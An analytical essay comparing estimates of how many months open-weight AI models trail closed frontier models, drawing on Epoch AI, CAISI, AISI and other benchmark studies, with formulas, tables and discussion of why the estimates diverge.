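lag = follower's release date − release date of that earlier model

On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 4 November, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

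The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had scored 368 by then, but that doesn't affect the lag, which runs from the date a leader first reached 337.

The average lag over a period is therefore longer than the lag at release:

average lag = lag at release + half the time until the next release

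Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released in late July, about 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If K3 had remained the best open-weight model for those 100 days, the lag would have grown from 95 to 195 days, averaging 145. A researcher could therefore correctly report either a lag of about three months at release or an average lag of nearly five months over the whole period.

Raschka found no steady trend in how far behind models were at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind in December 2026.

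### The main measurements

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it averaged the time open-weight models had taken to reach each level since January 2023. In May 2026 it instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

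CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a model from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

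The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

Another analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning their questions are not freely available. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model did.

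*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It uses different benchmarks for each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match that era's first leading closed model.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 |
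| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five fields | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | First closed model of the agent era | 4.8 |
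| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from how researchers treat near-ties. In May, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model's score was higher by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would increase the average lag from four months to six.

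The gap in points suggests that six is nearer the truth. Open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 months ≈ 7 months

Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from 3.5 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. This is weak evidence that followers fell further behind, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and the 90% confidence interval for the earlier one ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

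Training aimed at public benchmarks probably matters more. Judging by DeepSeek's reported results, V4-Pro was about two months behind the leaders. CAISI put the lag at eight months. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4-Pro did badly. The table shows some of CAISI's results, in percent.

| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
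| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4-Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the two public tests that DeepSeek had also reported, but fell well behind on the private ones. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. Its developer rated it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, far below even Opus 4.6.

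Without cheating, developers can build practice tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, and the model then improves more on that benchmark than on other work. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do because they want to look close behind. He adds that they can buy training environments at a steep discount some time after American labs have paid full price. He still considers their models strong.

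The difference between public and private test results may have other causes. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. Closed models may have had an advantage on some supposedly private tests, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. But poor hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. V4-Pro also did poorly on the public hacking test, which suggests that a test's subject matters as well as whether its questions are secret.

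A follower can lead in one skill while trailing by months in another, as Kimi K3 shows. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), in July it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites. That month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tests.

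The measured lag also varies with the length of the task. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The evidence from long attacks is weaker because AISI had only a few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

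### Whether followers are catching up

Researchers disagree about the trend as well as the current lag. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar current figure, 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. But open-weight developers had matched only models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months is at the upper end of AISI's range, though he used a different index.

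The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite, that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each new era:

- In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI had offered that model to developers.
- In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months.
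- In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, not much less than the 8.5 months of the previous era.

The leaders were also releasing models faster. The average interval between their releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 and then 51. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives:

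510 ÷ 213 ≈ 2.4 releases

258 ÷ 120 ≈ 2.2 releases

147 ÷ 51 ≈ 2.9 releases

Followers were at least as many releases behind in the agent era as they were before it. This measure is also crude, because newer releases may each bring a smaller improvement, but it shows that a shorter catch-up time doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that a single index can easily mislead. In June he drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on 3 December. He didn't trust this forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

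### Models that leaders have not released

All these lags are counted from the day a leader releases a model, but the leader may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 came out 114 days after Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

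Followers also test their models before release, so the lag between the two groups' finished models is:

lag in training = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level after 175 days. If Amazon held Ergo back for 30 days, an invented figure, the lag in training was 175 + 114 − 30 = 259 days, or about eight and a half months. That is about three months longer than the measured lag.

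Leaders can also give a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Counting only models on general sale would leave out the highest-scoring of the four.

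Outsiders can't score models that are never released, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason. The size of the error is unknown and may change over time. If leading developers start withholding more of their best models, open-weight models will seem to catch up even if the leaders' private lead is growing.

### The lag between OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading companies also fall behind one another. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On the ECI, OpenAI gained only about 3 points from GPT-4 (March 2023) to the last version of GPT-4o (November 2024). Its reasoning model o1 (December 2024) then scored about 13 points more than GPT-4o.

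Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow the same calculation with Anthropic as the follower instead of open-weight models. Anthropic gained 5 points in the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 9 a year. It gained another 9 points over the next six and a half months, or about 17 a year.

| Anthropic model | ECI | First OpenAI model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
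| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 147.2 | o3 (April 2025) | 166 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 42 days |

The individual lags are rough estimates, because Sonnet 4.5 and o3 were almost tied and each score is uncertain by several points. Claude Opus 4 had been only 36 days behind in May 2025, largely because o3 had just come out. But Anthropic clearly gained on OpenAI during the winter.

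Reasoning models are a convincing explanation for OpenAI's speed-up. The frontier rose by 6 points a year before they appeared and by 14 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it released the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than half a year before its own speed-up.

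There are several competing explanations for Anthropic:

- **Hardware for larger models.** Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI would have too few servers for the largest models until mid to late 2026, while Anthropic and Google would have large numbers of Google's new chips in 2026. However, OpenAI still led on the ECI in April 2026, so any shortage had not stopped it from improving.
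- **A jump in training compute.** Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that one striking result on agent tasks may reflect an unusually large increase in compute that a company can't keep repeating. Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP figure doesn't settle this, since its strongest models may have taken more.
- **Focus.** Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI as distracted by plans for videos, devices, advertising and a social network while Anthropic concentrated on coding agents.
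- **AI's help with research.** Todd thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

These explanations can all be partly true, and public data can't show how much each one contributes. Some of the change may also come from the tests, because benchmark makers turned to coding and agents, the skills in which Anthropic had specialised.

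The ECI may understate how well Anthropic did. According to Second Thoughts, insiders nearly all agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Yet it only drew level on the index. Cloutier and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, but that people considered Anthropic's combination of model and coding tool better to use.

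### Why a lag doesn't reveal how followers caught up

A lag measures how long a follower took to catch up but doesn't show how it did so. Moonshot could have reached Fable 5.1's level with a 64-day lag through any combination of reading papers, building on other companies' released weights, distilling rival models, hiring experienced staff and making its own discoveries.

The length of a lag can sometimes rule out one way of catching up. Epoch estimates that a follower needs about three months to train a model with a new method, so it is unlikely that Moonshot copied Fable 5.1's whole recipe in two months. It must have already had most of the necessary methods. It could still have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stage of post-training, which takes much less time.

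Money and access to American chips don't determine the lag on their own either. Amazon has plenty of both, but its Ergo is about three months further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's figures. This doesn't show that Moonshot is the more capable developer, because Amazon may have chosen to build a cheap model instead of the best one it could.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how Z.ai keeps up is that it is very good at building models. The company grew out of a Tsinghua University group that released its first GLM model in 2021. This experience makes the explanation plausible, but according to Cohen and Levinthal's theory, it also makes the company better at learning from rivals.

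Tracking how followers' lag changes after leaders block distillation could help separate the effect of distillation from that of other ways of catching up. The same test would work when a leader stops publishing. The effect would have to be large to stand out, because lags at release have varied by more than three months between open-weight models, and because rivals could switch to a different route.

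### Benchmark parity and actual use

Open-weight models are popular by some measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they made up eight of the ten most used models, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google to become the first open-weight developer to lead in number of requests.

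OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its users may be unusually sensitive to price. Token counts are also a poor measure of the work's value, since people can use a cheap model for tasks that wouldn't justify the price of an expensive one.

People who use both open-weight and closed models often still prefer the closed ones. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, but SemiAnalysis kept using Fable for its daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's better tools and the limits of benchmarks. Lambert finds that open-weight models handle long tasks less reliably, so he has to restart them more often. High scores don't guarantee that people will use a closed model either. Lambert points out that few people chose Google's Gemini 3 for agent work despite its excellent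 results.

Professional work shows a larger gap than website building does. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which converts a lead into an expected share of wins:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

Fable 5's answer should therefore beat K3's in about five comparisons out of eight. Open-weight models had more trouble with long documents. On a test that required finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41%.

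A lag of a few months can also matter more for long tasks than for short ones. Using data from METR, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete half the time. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the leaders' advantage is:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours. A customer with two-hour tasks may not notice the difference, while one with ten-hour tasks may need the closed model.

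Mozilla surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of respondents complained about poor model performance, fewer than named the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or the difficulty of running the models (23%).

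Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in blaming tools rather than models. Developers who use both open and closed models can also send their hardest tasks to the closed one, which would give them less reason to complain about the open one. Still, the answers fit the calculations of what it takes to serve a model the size of K3. A company can download a model that nearly matches the leader's and still pay for the leader's service because running its own copy is too much trouble.
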